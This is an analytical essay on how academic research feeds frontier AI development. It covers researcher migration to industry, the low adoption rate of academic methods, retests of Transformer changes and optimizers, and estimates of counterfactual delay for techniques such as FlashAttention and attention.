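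OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) describes Sora, a video generator, as "a diffusion transformer" and cites Peebles and Xie. Sora works on patches that extend through time as well as space. The report has 13 authors, with Tim Brooks first and Bill Peebles second. Peebles's home page, *William (Bill) Peebles*, confirms that he is the William Peebles who wrote the earlier paper. The dates also fit:

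| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | Peebles and Xie publish the diffusion transformer |
| Spring 2023 | Peebles completes his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley |
| 15 February 2024 | OpenAI publishes its report on Sora |

The diffusion transformer counts as mixed under the rules used here, though there is a reasonable case for calling it industry work. The paper lists only Berkeley and New York University under the title, and the method is a chapter of Peebles's thesis, *Generative Models of Images and Neural Networks* (2023). However, according to a footnote in the paper, Peebles did the work during an internship at Meta, and he thanks Xie in the thesis as his mentor there.

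*Generative Models for Image and Long Video Synthesis* (Brooks, 2023), written under the same Berkeley adviser, Alexei Efros, covered a subject close to Sora's. OpenAI's report cites a paper on long videos that Brooks wrote as a student, but as an example of generative adversarial networks, an older type of model. Brooks seems to have brought experience with the problem more than the method OpenAI used.

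OpenAI could have used diffusion transformers without hiring Peebles, since he and Xie had released their code. The survey *Generative Models* (2026) lists the Stable Diffusion 3 series as another product of the same approach. Neither researcher was an author of the Stable Diffusion 3 paper, so the models' developers probably learned the method from Peebles and Xie's publication.

Peebles may still have saved OpenAI time. He and Xie had tested four ways of giving the network information about how noisy an image was and what it should show. After 400,000 training steps, the best design's error score was nearly half that of the simplest one. Someone who has run such experiments usually remembers many failures that never reached the paper. OpenAI left Sora's implementation details out of its report, so outsiders can't tell how much his experience helped.

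Sora was not a general model either. *Voditelj Sore napušta OpenAI*, in the Croatian technology magazine Bug, reports that OpenAI dropped Sora in spring 2026 and that Peebles announced his departure the following month. He thanked the company for letting his team explore ideas outside its main direction. The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* describes the decision as part of a broader cut to "side projects" that used a lot of computing power. The link from Peebles's paper to Sora is well documented, but it doesn't establish that hiring him improved OpenAI's general models.

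### How many researchers have moved

Akcigit and colleagues, from the University of Chicago, the US Census Bureau and the Economic Innovation Group, matched published researchers to American employment records. This let them follow 42,000 AI researchers between 2001 and 2021, including those who had stopped publishing.

| | Around 2001 | Around 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers who worked in industry | 48% | 68% |
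| AI papers from industry | 27% | 32% |
| AI patents from industry | 86% | 95% |
| Top 1% of earnings in industry (2015 dollars) | $595,000 | $1.94 million |
| Top 1% of earnings in academia (2015 dollars) | $301,000 | $392,000 |

The 68% figure is for 2019. Even at the end of the period, only about 3.4% of academic AI researchers left for industry each year, up from 2.2% earlier. About 70% of those who left were still in industry five years later.

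The team measured how moving to industry changed academics' output by comparing them with academics who moved to another university. The two groups worked in the same fields and were of similar age, and the comparison covered the three years before and after each move. By the third year, those who went to industry published about 65% fewer papers than expected from the comparison group and obtained 530% more patents (6.3 times as many). Patents were rare to begin with, however, and the chance of having any in a given year rose by only 6 percentage points.

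The comparison left out people who stayed in the same university job. This has the advantage that everyone compared had been willing to change jobs. But moving to another university may itself raise a researcher's output, for example by providing a better laboratory, so a comparison with people who stayed might show a smaller drop in papers.

The study has several limits as evidence about frontier models:

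- The records end in 2021, and the analysis of papers and patents covers only moves made between 2004 and 2018. ChatGPT came out in 2022.
- "Industry" includes every employer outside higher education. A hospital, a bank and a non-profit institute such as Ai2 all count.
- It covers only jobs in the United States, and misses some doctoral students whose stipends don't appear in the employment records.
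- It found that young researchers increasingly went to companies at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees. Google turned 20 in 2018, so some of the rise after 2017 may come from Google changing category. OpenAI was too young to qualify at any point.

The paper is also a working paper that has not been through peer review.

*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) used publication records and online professional profiles to follow about 150,000 computer scientists in many countries. Between 2005 and 2020, the share of new PhDs who worked in academia three years after graduating fell from around 61% to 47%, while the share at six large technology companies rose from 5% to 11%. The remaining 42% in 2020 worked elsewhere, a group that includes anyone at OpenAI, which is not one of the six. The figures cover all of computer science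 and end before the recent boom. Nobody yet has comparable numbers for the boom years, which matter most to a forecaster.

They estimate a similar fall in publishing. Five years after moving, researchers at the six companies published about 57% fewer papers than those who had taken tenure-track jobs, which can lead to a permanent professorship. For AI papers alone, the drop was about 46%.

### Evidence on training, selection and transfer

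The drop in publishing among researchers who join companies shows that their work changes, but it doesn't show what they gained from university. The best evidence on training comes from students whose professors left. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, cited by Miserocchi and colleagues, found that students founded fewer AI start-ups after technology companies hired professors away. If universities only selected talented people, losing a professor should have made little difference. But founding a start-up takes different skills from improving a model, and professors provide contacts and recommendations as well as teaching.

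Researchers get some of their training at companies. In his thesis, Peebles credits a postdoctoral researcher at MIT with showing him "the ropes of deep learning", and Xie, at Meta, with helping him develop more methodical research habits. He also did three internships during his doctorate.

There is also good evidence that companies select many people who were already exceptional by academic standards. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2025) found that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to move to industry. Comparing their later work with that of the average graduate would therefore exaggerate how much university had taught them.

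ICLR, a leading AI conference, publishes its referees' ratings for both accepted and rejected papers. Miserocchi and colleagues used these ratings to study about 18,000 people who first submitted between 2017 and 2020, comparing accepted authors with rejected authors who had similar ratings and careers. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six companies by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the following two years.

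Two people with equally good papers have presumably learned about the same amount, so acceptance probably led to more moves to companies because employers could see it. The effect was largest for students and postdoctoral researchers. Among students, acceptance made only men more likely to join a company, while it made women more likely to get a tenure-track job. Ability alone can't explain this difference, so people's preferences or employers' habits must also affect who joins a company.

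The ICLR result shows that companies use publications to choose people. Doctoral training could still be valuable, because nearly everyone in the comparison already had some research training. A better test would compare the later contributions to AI systems of people who only just got into a doctoral programme and people who only just missed. Even then, the rejected applicants might learn the same skills at a company.

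The only evidence that people bring methods with them when they join companies comes from individual cases such as Peebles's. Neither of the large studies records which methods people took with them. This transfer also matters less when the method is already public, as it was with both AlexNet and the diffusion transformer. On this evidence, a cut in university places would eventually slow companies down, probably mainly because fewer researchers would be trained, but nobody has a good estimate of how large that effect would be.

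### New companies and joint posts

Whole research groups sometimes move by founding a company. Inferact and RadixArk, both founded in 2026, grew out of the Berkeley projects vLLM and SGLang. In *Import AI 482*, Clark describes another recent example, Noeri, which Stanford professors Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin launched with $110 million. Choi and Guestrin say they are building on their own research into models that keep learning after release, models that teach themselves, and small models that direct teams of other models.

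This is an unusually direct claim of transfer, because the founders name the research they are taking with them. But they are also trying to attract customers and investors, and Clark notes that Noeri has given few technical details. Unlike Peebles's move to OpenAI, launching a company doesn't put the methods into an existing frontier model. For its methods to reach frontier models, Noeri would have to build a competitive model, sell its technology or publish work that others adopt.

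Other academics keep their university posts while working for a company. In 2014, DeepMind hired the seven founders of two Oxford University start-ups, and three of them remained professors at the university. Akcigit and colleagues found that 11.5% of academic AI researchers held more than one job in 2017–2021, up from 9.9% in 2001–2016. The true figures are higher, since the employment records leave out most consulting work. AI World analysed the papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference and reports that many leading authors now combine university roles with posts at major AI laboratories, but it doesn't give a percentage.

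Professors with joint posts at a university and a company can keep supervising students, which can preserve some of the training that a full departure would end. Joint posts also let methods and unpublished results move between the university and the company for years. Because these professors have not left academia, they can't be traced by a departure date.

### Double counting and misplaced credit

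Counting a paper and the hiring of its author as separate contributions can credit the same progress twice. Suppose the diffusion transformer saved OpenAI six months, and OpenAI could have got it from either the paper or Peebles. Crediting six months to the paper and another six to hiring Peebles would give a total of twelve. Asking what would have happened without just one of them would undercount instead, because OpenAI could still have got the idea from the other, so each would appear to have contributed nothing.

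In this example, the correct total for the paper and the hire is six months. A researcher who has already counted the paper among a model's techniques should credit the hire only with extra benefits, such as avoiding failed experiments or inventing something new.

Another common mistake is to credit a person's whole career to their last university. That would credit Berkeley with the diffusion transformer, although Peebles developed it at Meta and had learned to do research at MIT before Berkeley. Sutskever spent about two years at Google between Toronto and co-founding OpenAI, so crediting Toronto with all his work at OpenAI would leave out whatever he learned at Google. Noeri is linked to Stanford, but Stanford was not the only place that prepared Guestrin to found it. His earlier company, Turi, grew out of a University of Washington project, and he ran machine learning at Apple after Apple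 bought Turi in 2016.

Famous cases also make transfer seem more common than it is. People remember Peebles because a well-known product used his method, and forget graduates whose employers never worked on their thesis topics. A fair estimate would start with a complete list, such as everyone who joined a company's research staff in one year, and check whether the company's later models used each person's earlier work. For closed developers, outsiders can compile much of that list from public profiles, but they can seldom find out which methods the models used.

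## What share of academic papers works at large scale

For every university method with a documented use in a large model, academics publish hundreds of papers that no frontier developer is known to have used. Working backwards from finished models misses these papers, so it makes academic research look more successful than it is.

### Counting the papers

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers papers on foundation models (large models that people adapt to many tasks) from eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. It assigns each paper to its senior author's employer. Of these papers, 4,851 came from academics at 611 institutions, 1,425 from 163 companies, and 239 from hospitals, independent researchers and others.

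The academic total includes some joint papers, because only the senior author's employer determines a paper's group. The three groups add up to 6,515 papers, but the conferences accepted only 5,889 of them, so the totals seem to include about 600 that one conference rejected or their authors withdrew. Without those, the academic total would be closer to 4,400.

At least 12 academic or mixed works from those years have a documented or probable link to large models: FlashAttention, LLM.int8(), ring attention, DPO, vLLM, SGLang, SWE-bench, DataComp-LM, the chunked delta rule, DeepSeekMoE, DeepSeek's balancing method and Muon. The adopted share depends on which papers they are compared with:

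| Papers compared | Known adoptions | Academic papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12 | 4,851 | 0.25% (1 in 400) |
| Those that introduce algorithms | 10 | about 2,300 | 0.4% (1 in 230) |
| Those on pretraining | 7 | about 645 | 1.1% (1 in 90) |
| All, if companies use ten times as many as outsiders know of | 120 | 4,851 | 2.5% (1 in 40) |

The estimates in the middle rows assume that academic papers cover the same mix of subjects as the whole collection, in which 47.4% introduce algorithms and 13.3% concern pretraining. The match is also rough in other ways. For example, Muon first appeared on a website, so it is not among the 4,851 papers. Even by the generous estimate in the last row, 39 out of 40 papers go unused.

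Many of those papers were never meant to improve frontier models. Nearly a third of the collection is empirical studies, which may teach developers something without giving them a method to adopt. Papers that claim a better way to train models and turn out to be wrong are more worrying.

### Retesting changes to the Transformer

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues reimplemented dozens of published changes to the Transformer in one codebase at Google. They started from a 223-million-parameter model, made one change at a time and trained each version on about 34 billion tokens with almost the same settings. They then tested the models on language understanding, summarising, answering questions and translation.

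| Version | Final loss (lower is better) | Training steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| Original Transformer, slightly updated | 1.838 | 3.50 |
| RMSNorm | 1.821 | 3.68 |
| SwiGLU | 1.789 | 3.53 |
| Mixture-of-experts | 1.785 | 3.20 |
| Switch Transformer, another mixture-of-experts | 1.758 | 3.18 |
| Transparent attention | 1.874 | 3.33 |
| Universal Transformer | 2.053 | 0.88 |

Of the 51 versions in the results, 15 ended with a lower loss than the original. Five of those were variants of one idea, the gated activation function behind SwiGLU. Most of the changes that helped were small, added parameters or computing time, or had been developed in the same codebase.

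Narang and colleagues wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques to check whether they had implemented the methods badly, and all six who replied confirmed that the code was right. They also tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which reuses one block of layers repeatedly. Only two performed better than their first attempt, and neither matched the original Transformer.

One reason for caution is that Noam Shazeer, who had proposed SwiGLU, co-wrote the paper. But developers outside Google have since widely adopted SwiGLU and mixture-of-experts, which is better evidence that they work than any single test. The tested methods came from companies as well as universities, so the high failure rate applies to published research in general. RMSNorm, from the University of Edinburgh, was one of the clearer successes.

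Five years later, Zhao, Lu and colleagues repeated the exercise at Tencent with 19 mostly newer changes (*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, 2026). They trained models of 1.2 billion parameters and averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks. Six changes appeared to help, but only two of those results remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of methods tested. One of the two, HybridNorm, then failed at 3 billion parameters, where training broke down in all three runs, each with different random starting weights and data order.

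Softpick, the one method that passed, sets below-average attention weights to zero and raised the average score by 0.9 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues chose the 19 methods by hand and tuned none of them, so their results don't give a failure rate for all recent research. But the results agree closely with those of the earlier test, even though they come from larger models and different methods.

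The Tencent team also found that a change could seriously damage a model while raising the loss only slightly. Replacing the softmax in attention with a sigmoid function raised the loss by 2.4%, but the benchmark average fell from 48.3% to 32.2%.

### Retesting optimizers

Wen, Hall and colleagues at Stanford compared AdamW with ten other optimizers in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025). They tuned each optimizer separately for models of up to about half a billion parameters, changing one setting at a time until no change noticeably lowered the loss.

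They then measured how much training data each optimizer saved. For each model size, they fitted a curve to AdamW's loss L after D tokens:

L(D) = αD^(−B) + β

If a rival reaches some loss after 10 billion tokens and the curve shows that AdamW would need 13 billion, the speed-up is 1.3. Published papers had claimed speed-ups of 2 for several of these optimizers. Wen and colleagues found much less:

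| Model parameters | Best speed-up over tuned AdamW |
|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 1.4 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 billion | about 1.3 |
| 1.2 billion | about 1.1 |

At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon did about as well as NAdamW, a small modification of Adam from 2016. Its average benchmark score was also no better than AdamW's (66.98 against 67.15). The speed-ups are measured in tokens and leave out the extra computation in each step, which efficient code can keep below 10%. At the largest size, that computation could cancel most of the saving.

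These results are hard to reconcile with Muon's success at Chinese companies. Moonshot measured a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.9, but Wen and colleagues object that Moonshot reused AdamW's settings, tested only one ratio of data to model size and compared unfinished runs. Their fitted curves predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. But Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek have all trained far larger models with Muon, and they had strong reasons to test it first. Their choice is good evidence that Muon helps at that scale, though the gain may well be smaller than 1.9.

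### Why gains disappear

Authors can report an impressive speed-up by comparing their method with a weak baseline. Wen and colleagues traced several claimed speed-ups to a learning rate from OpenAI's GPT-3 recipe, which later papers had reused for models of about 100 million parameters. Correcting that setting made the baseline optimizer, AdamW, up to twice as fast, as large a gain as many papers had claimed for new optimizers. Readers have reason to doubt a speed-up if the baseline's settings come from an older paper and the authors report no search for better ones.

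Two methods can be unequally tuned even when they use identical settings. Lion, a rival optimizer to AdamW, works best with a weight decay of about 0.6, while AdamW works best with about 0.1, so a shared value of 0.1 puts Lion at a disadvantage. The warning signs in a paper are one set of settings shared by every method, or a long search for the new method's settings and a short one for its rival's.

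Researchers disagree about whether to tune settings separately for each method they compare. Narang and colleagues kept settings fixed because they thought a useful improvement should work without special tuning, and Zhao and colleagues did the same. This is a reasonable test of whether an architecture is easy to adopt. It is less fair to optimizers, because the learning rate is part of how an optimizer works, and a company about to spend millions of dollars on a training run will tune the learning rate anyway.

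Some gains are real in small models but shrink as the models grow. Wen and colleagues' speed-ups are the clearest example, and a paper that tested only the smallest size would have missed the trend. When a paper reports results at several sizes, readers can compare the gain at the smallest size with the gain at the largest. It also matters whether the training runs finished. The ranking of optimizers can change late in training, when the learning rate falls, so a lead halfway through is poor evidence.

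Other gains overlap, so they don't add up when methods are combined. The optimizers Muon, Soap and Kron use different update rules, but each gave a speed-up of about 1.3 times on the smaller models, and a developer would normally choose only one of them. In the Tencent tests at 1.2 billion parameters, selective attention added 0.4 points and normalising the queries and keys added 0.5, but using both added only 0.2. Each figure comes from a single run, so the exact numbers are unreliable. Gundlach and colleagues found the same overlap when they removed parts of a modern Transformer. The overlap doesn't show up in a paper's results if its baseline lacks improvements that frontier models already have.

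Selective publication further lowers the share of published methods that work. Suppose researchers test 100 ideas, of which five work. If their experiments detect 80% of the good ideas and give false positives for 5% of the bad ones, they will find four real successes and about five false ones. If they publish only these, more than half the published methods won't work, even though nobody cheated. Warning signs in a paper are a single run for each method, a gain no larger than the difference between random seeds, and no mention of anything that failed.

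Hao and colleagues found some indirect evidence of unreported work. For 140 papers, they could compare the number of GPUs reported in the paper with the number its first author gave them, and 46% of these authors said they had used more. Respondents suggested that they might have used the extra GPUs for experiments they left out of the paper. Leaving out experiments is often harmless, but readers can't tell what those experiments found.

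### The compute available to academics

Good comparisons require many training runs, but most academics have enough compute for only a few. In the 2024 survey that Allen and Taufer cite, the typical academic had about four GPUs, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Hao and colleagues also found a median of four GPUs among the roughly one in six accepted papers that stated the number.

The surveyed authors spent an average of about five months on a project. Four A100 GPUs running for that long at 40% of their maximum speed would perform about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is enough for about five runs like the largest in the Stanford optimizer study, which is too few to tune two optimizers properly at that size. It is also less than one five-thousandth of the compute used to train Llama 3 405B.

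Hardware can affect which method performs best. A competing study by Semenov and colleagues found that two optimizers, AdEMAMix and Mars, beat Muon. Wen and colleagues think the main reason is batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update. Semenov's most thoroughly tuned experiments used at most 100,000 tokens per batch, apparently on one to eight H100 GPUs. Wen's group used at least 400,000 because smaller batches would have left part of its larger cluster idle. Frontier developers also use large clusters, so results from careful experiments on a few GPUs may not apply to their models.

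Besiroglu and colleagues found that the share of the most compute-intensive notable models built by academic labs fell from around 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. In papers at NeurIPS 2021, teams with industry authors reported hardware five times as powerful as that of academic teams.

Public computing helps some researchers. Allen and Taufer report that the pilot of America's National AI Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026, the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to operate the permanent version. But access to national computing has been uneven. Researchers at the most research-active universities used about three-quarters of the computing time between 2014 and 2023.

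Donated compute is harder to add up, but it can make a big difference to a project. The Stanford optimizer study had support from Google's research cloud and a cloud credits programme. It used 128 of Google's TPU chips, which it treats as equivalent to about 12 H100s. That is three times as many GPUs as a typical researcher has, and H100s are faster than most of the GPUs researchers use.

### Academics often study old models

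Academics who test finished models face a related problem. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined papers that evaluate language models in medicine, law, coding, education and science. It used Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, to compare the best model in each paper with the best one available at the time of testing.

The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind. (The abstract gives an earlier estimate, 10.85.) For comparison, 7.9 points separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months later. GPT-4o was still the most common main model in papers from early 2026, although much stronger models were available.

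The 10-point gap is a rough estimate because it depends on when researchers ran their tests, and fewer than a fifth of the full papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could read gave a date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication. If many researchers ran their tests earlier than that, the true gap is smaller, because the best models available to them were weaker.

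Gringras and Salahshoor blame slow peer review and the price of the best models, which can cost 10 to 100 times as much to test as a cheaper one from the same company. Their sample consists of applied evaluations and leaves out papers that only propose a technique, so it is weak evidence about training methods. But it suggests a risk for research on prompting and post-training, because a method that fixes a weakness in GPT-4o is of little use to a developer whose current model no longer has that weakness.

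### What small tests can and can't predict

Small experiments are more useful when researchers measure how the results change with size. Wen and colleagues used their smaller runs to predict the best settings for a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained with AdamW. The predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best they found in a full search at that size. Frontier developers rely on the same approach because tuning their largest runs by trial and error would take too much compute.

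Zhao and colleagues also found that results at 1.2 billion parameters partly held at 3 billion. All seven promising changes that finished training at the larger size still beat the baseline, and two bad ones still did much worse. But the order of the promising changes shifted a lot, and Softpick fell from first to sixth. Tests at the smaller size seemed to separate good changes from bad ones, but they didn't identify the best.

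Small tests can also lead researchers to reject good ideas. Suppose an old method's error falls with compute C as C^(−0.05) and a new method's as 1.1 × C^(−0.06), where C = 1 is the compute used in the small test. In that test, the new method's error is 10% higher. The errors are equal when C^0.01 = 1.1, at about 14,000 times the compute of the small test, and the new method's error is lower beyond that.

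A group with four GPUs could never run the larger experiment, but it could still see the trend, because the new method would be only 5% worse at 100 times the compute. Small experiments also understated the Transformer's lead over the LSTM.

A negative result can identify a real problem in a method that is still worth repairing. Hyper-connections, which ByteDance introduced, widen the paths between layers. In the Tencent tests, they lowered the benchmark average by 2 points at 1.2 billion parameters, and training failed at 3 billion. These results are harder to interpret because the team had left out part of the original design, which didn't fit its code. DeepSeek also found the original design unstable, but it added a constraint and used the modified version in DeepSeek-V4.

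The best optimizer also depends on the amount of training data. On the smaller models, Muon was best at one to four times the amount of data that the Chinchilla study recommends, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times. Developers sometimes train on more than 50 times the recommended amount, so a test with little data could lead them to choose the wrong optimizer.

### A checklist for new papers

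1. **Does the method address a current cost or weakness?** Check recent technical reports to see whether developers still have the problem.
2. **Is the baseline up to date?** For a language model, it should have RMSNorm, SwiGLU or something similar, and a well-tuned optimizer.
3. **Did both methods get the same tuning effort?** Look for the range of settings tried for each, and for a separate search over learning rates.
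4. **What happens to the gain as models grow?** Three sizes covering at least a hundredfold range of compute are much better than one. A gain that halves at each step will probably be gone at the frontier.
5. **Did the runs finish, with a realistic amount of data?** Ignore leads from the middle of training.
6. **Is the gain larger than the noise?** In the Tencent tests, the team regarded anything under about half a percentage point as possible chance.
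7. **Do benchmarks agree with the loss?** This matters most for changes to attention.
8. **Did the authors measure time and memory on real hardware?** Savings in FLOP or tokens can vanish if each step takes longer.
9. **Has anyone else reproduced it in different code?** A report from a company that trained a large model with the method is the best evidence of all.

Several of these questions can be skipped for methods that leave a model's output unchanged, such as FlashAttention. Muon would have failed the fourth question when it first appeared, but it did well on the third because of the competition in the speedrun.

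Even a paper that passes the list will probably not reach a large model. If adopted methods are ten times as likely to pass as unused ones, the estimated chance for a pretraining paper rises from 1 in 90 to about 10% once it passes.

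## Estimating how long industry would have taken without academia

An academic technique can be used in every frontier model and still have made almost no difference to when those models arrived. Byte-pair encoding is probably an example. The Edinburgh group published it for translation in 2015, but Mike Schuster and Kaisuke Nakajima at Google had described a similar method, wordpieces, in 2012. Wordpieces also build a vocabulary by merging neighbouring symbols, but choose each merge by how well it helps predict the text. Google used them in its translation system in 2016. Without the Edinburgh paper, other developers would probably have copied Google's method.

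The value of a technique therefore depends on both how much it helps and the counterfactual delay.

### A gain expressed in months

If methods improve efficiency r-fold a year, they improve it by a factor of r^(m/12) in m months. Setting this equal to a technique's gain g and solving for m gives the technique's value in months of progress:

m = 12 × ln(g)/ln(r)

Barnett takes r = 3 from Ho and colleagues. Their estimate is very uncertain, so the table also shows a rate twice as fast.

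| Gain | Example | Months at r = 3 | Months at r = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | FlashAttention on BERT-large | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 | The best new optimizers on small models | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| 1.7 | FlashAttention on GPT-2, compared with NVIDIA's software | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| 10 | Early reasoning models on some benchmarks | 25 | 15 |

A given gain saves less time when progress is faster, because other improvements make up for its absence sooner. Growth in compute also reduces the time saved. If training compute also grows 4.1-fold a year, a 1.3-fold gain equals only about 1.3 months of the combined growth.

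Suppose academics publish a technique with a gain of 1.3 in January, and companies would otherwise have found it in July. At r = 3, companies without it would be 2.9 months behind until July and then catch up. A forecast for two years later wouldn't change.

The delay also limits how much later any capability would arrive without the academic work, because a company could at worst wait for the technique. A tenfold gain equals 25 months of progress at r = 3, but if a company would have found the technique one month later, publishing it brings no capability forward by more than a month.

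In practice, companies train large models at intervals rather than continuously. If a company trains one a year and learns of a technique just after starting a run, it may have to use the worse model until the next run. A short delay in discovering a technique can therefore affect users for a year, although it could equally fall between two runs and affect nobody.

### When a delay compounds

The calculation so far assumes that other research continues as usual. But if later work builds on the missing technique, that work is delayed too.

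If a fraction p of later progress can't start without the technique, a delay of D months stalls that part for D months and leaves the field p × D months behind even after the technique arrives. With a delay of six months and p = 10%, the lasting loss is 0.6 months. If all later progress depended on the technique, the loss would be six months, even if the technique's own gain were small.

Compounding can make a temporary setback permanent, but in this model it doesn't make the setback longer than the original delay. The loss may also shrink with time, because researchers who had to wait would have had better hardware and more related results when they started, and might have caught up quickly.

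FlashAttention shows some compounding. Dao and colleagues used it to train a small GPT-2 on texts of 4,096 tokens in 3.6 days. NVIDIA's Megatron-LM software took 4.7 days with texts a quarter as long and produced a model that predicted text less well (a perplexity of 18.2 against 17.5). Faster training on long texts made further research on them easier. *Not All Attention Is Equal* points out that FlashAttention saves more when several attention heads share their keys and values, because the GPU then has less data to move. Still, people were working on long texts and shared keys before FlashAttention, so p was probably well below a half.

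Techniques that make experiments cheaper can also compound by speeding up research in general. If a technique made all research 5% faster, going without it for six months would set progress back by about 0.3 months. This loss is small unless the delay is long.

### Estimating the delay from rival discoveries

The delay is the hardest number to estimate, because nobody can rerun history without a particular paper. The best evidence comes from cases where a company independently discovered the same thing at about the same time. Such cases are rare in the record, partly because once a method is public, researchers at companies use it and have no reason to find it again.

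Companies could still find a technique independently after academics first got it working and before the paper came out. Suppose a researcher studies ten academic techniques, each published four months after it first worked. Companies then had about 40 months in total to find them independently. If they found two of the ten in that time, they made roughly one discovery per 20 months, so the average delay without academia would be about 20 months. Four discoveries would suggest about ten months. If they found none, an average delay of less than a year would be unlikely, but the researcher could not tell from the data how much longer it was.

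This method assumes that companies are equally likely to find a technique in any month, although they look harder once they need it. The researcher would also need lab notebooks or dated code to establish who had which technique and when. Nobody seems to have made such a count for frontier models, so the evidence comes from individual cases.

### Memory-efficient attention

Google researchers published a way to compute exact attention with little memory in December 2021, five months before FlashAttention. Rabe and Staats (2021), in *Self-attention Does Not Need O(n^2) Memory*, process the keys and values in chunks and keep running totals, as FlashAttention does. Their method and FlashAttention share much of their mathematics but differ in what they save:

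| | Rabe and Staats, Google | FlashAttention, Stanford and Buffalo |
|---|---|---|
| First public | December 2021 | May 2022 |
| Main aim | Use less memory | Move less data to and from main memory |
| Extra memory compared with standard attention | 59 times less when running a model and 32 times less when computing gradients, at 16,384 tokens | Up to 20 times less |
| Speed compared with standard attention | 13% slower when running and 35% slower when computing gradients, at 16,384 tokens | Generally 2 to 4 times as fast |
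| Hardware | Google's TPU chips | NVIDIA's GPUs |

Dao's Stanford team put the whole computation into one GPU program. It updates a single copy of the output after each block, whereas Google's version stores a separate result for each chunk and combines them at the end. Dao's team also worked out the gradient formulas by hand, so their program has less to recompute.

These changes made a memory-saving method save time as well. Rabe and Staats suggest that they saw no similar speed-up partly because standard attention already balances a TPU's arithmetic and memory speed. Google therefore had less reason than most companies to look for FlashAttention.

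The underlying idea had come up several times before. Two NVIDIA engineers, Maxim Milakov and Natalia Gimelshein, described the running softmax in 2018. After publishing their first draft, Rabe and Staats learned that a 2019 paper by Jang and colleagues had also delayed the softmax division until the end, to reduce memory traffic when running a model. Rabe and Staats knew of no public code for it. These repeated discoveries suggest that companies would have kept finding the idea, but also that people could know about it for years without writing a fast program for training.

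Before FlashAttention, NVIDIA already had fast public code that fused the steps of attention for short texts. Almost every entry running on NVIDIA GPUs in a well-known BERT speed contest used it, but it only handled texts of up to 512 tokens and only ran on A100 GPUs. The Stanford team started from this code to build FlashAttention, which was only 5% faster at 512 tokens and was 4% slower at 128. FlashAttention's main addition was speed on longer texts.

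By early 2022, one company had published an algorithm for long texts and another had published a fast program for short ones. Developers were already training on texts of about 2,000 tokens, so an engineer at NVIDIA, Meta or OpenAI had a good reason to combine the algorithm and the program. A delay of 3 to 18 months seems reasonable. It would be near 3 months if someone was already working on the combination, and near 18 if companies did nothing until they needed much longer texts.

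Google published first, and the Stanford team knew its method and thanked Rabe and Staats for discussing it. The five months between the two papers are the time academics took to add the missing part. A company might have been faster or slower, so the gap is not an estimate of how much longer industry would have taken without academia.

The estimated gain also depends on the baseline. Training the medium-sized GPT-2 took 6.9 days with FlashAttention, 11.5 days with Megatron-LM and 21.0 days with Hugging Face's software. A frontier developer would have used something closer to Megatron-LM, so the relevant speedup is about 1.7 times rather than 3.

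### A longer academic lead

Attention is the usual example of a technique in which academia was years ahead of industry. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio published it for translation in September 2014, nearly three years before Google's Transformer. A Google team published a competing translation model the same month, but it encoded every sentence as a fixed-size vector. *Untangling tradeoffs between recurrence and self-attention in neural networks* (2020) lists some of the tasks that attention later improved, including reading comprehension and summarisation.

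But three years is how long a company took to build the Transformer on top of attention. Companies may have needed much less time to find attention itself. Seven weeks after the translation paper, DeepMind, which Google had bought that year, published the Neural Turing Machine. This network reads from a memory by weighting each location according to its similarity to a query, much as attention does. DeepMind tested it on simple tasks such as copying and sorting, so somebody would still have had to apply it to translation, which could have taken a few months or a couple of years.

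DeepMind's work also had academic roots. Its first author, Alex Graves, had used a simpler kind of attention to generate handwriting in 2013, when he was at the University of Toronto. If only the translation paper had been missing, DeepMind's version would probably have taken its place fairly soon. But Graves's earlier work would also have been missing if universities had done no such research. Near-simultaneous discoveries are therefore good evidence about the effect of losing a single paper, but estimates based on them understate the effect of a deep cut to academic research.

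### A company with an unpublished result

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers is the clearest recent case of a company developing a method first without publishing it. OpenAI released o1 two months before the Tülu 3 report came out, but a history based only on published methods would credit the report.

In the same case, OpenAI may have built on academic work. Reuters reported in July 2024, citing an unnamed source, that OpenAI's reasoning project resembled STaR, the 2022 method from Stanford and Google. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it used STaR. Academics may therefore deserve less credit for the 2024 method than the published record suggests, and more for the research that led to it.

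### What companies have stopped publishing

Most public evidence about publishing restrictions in 2025 comes from one Financial Times report on Google DeepMind. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) relays that DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before publishing. One researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, DeepMind blocked some papers completely. The company replied that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year, according to Joshua Berkowitz's blog.

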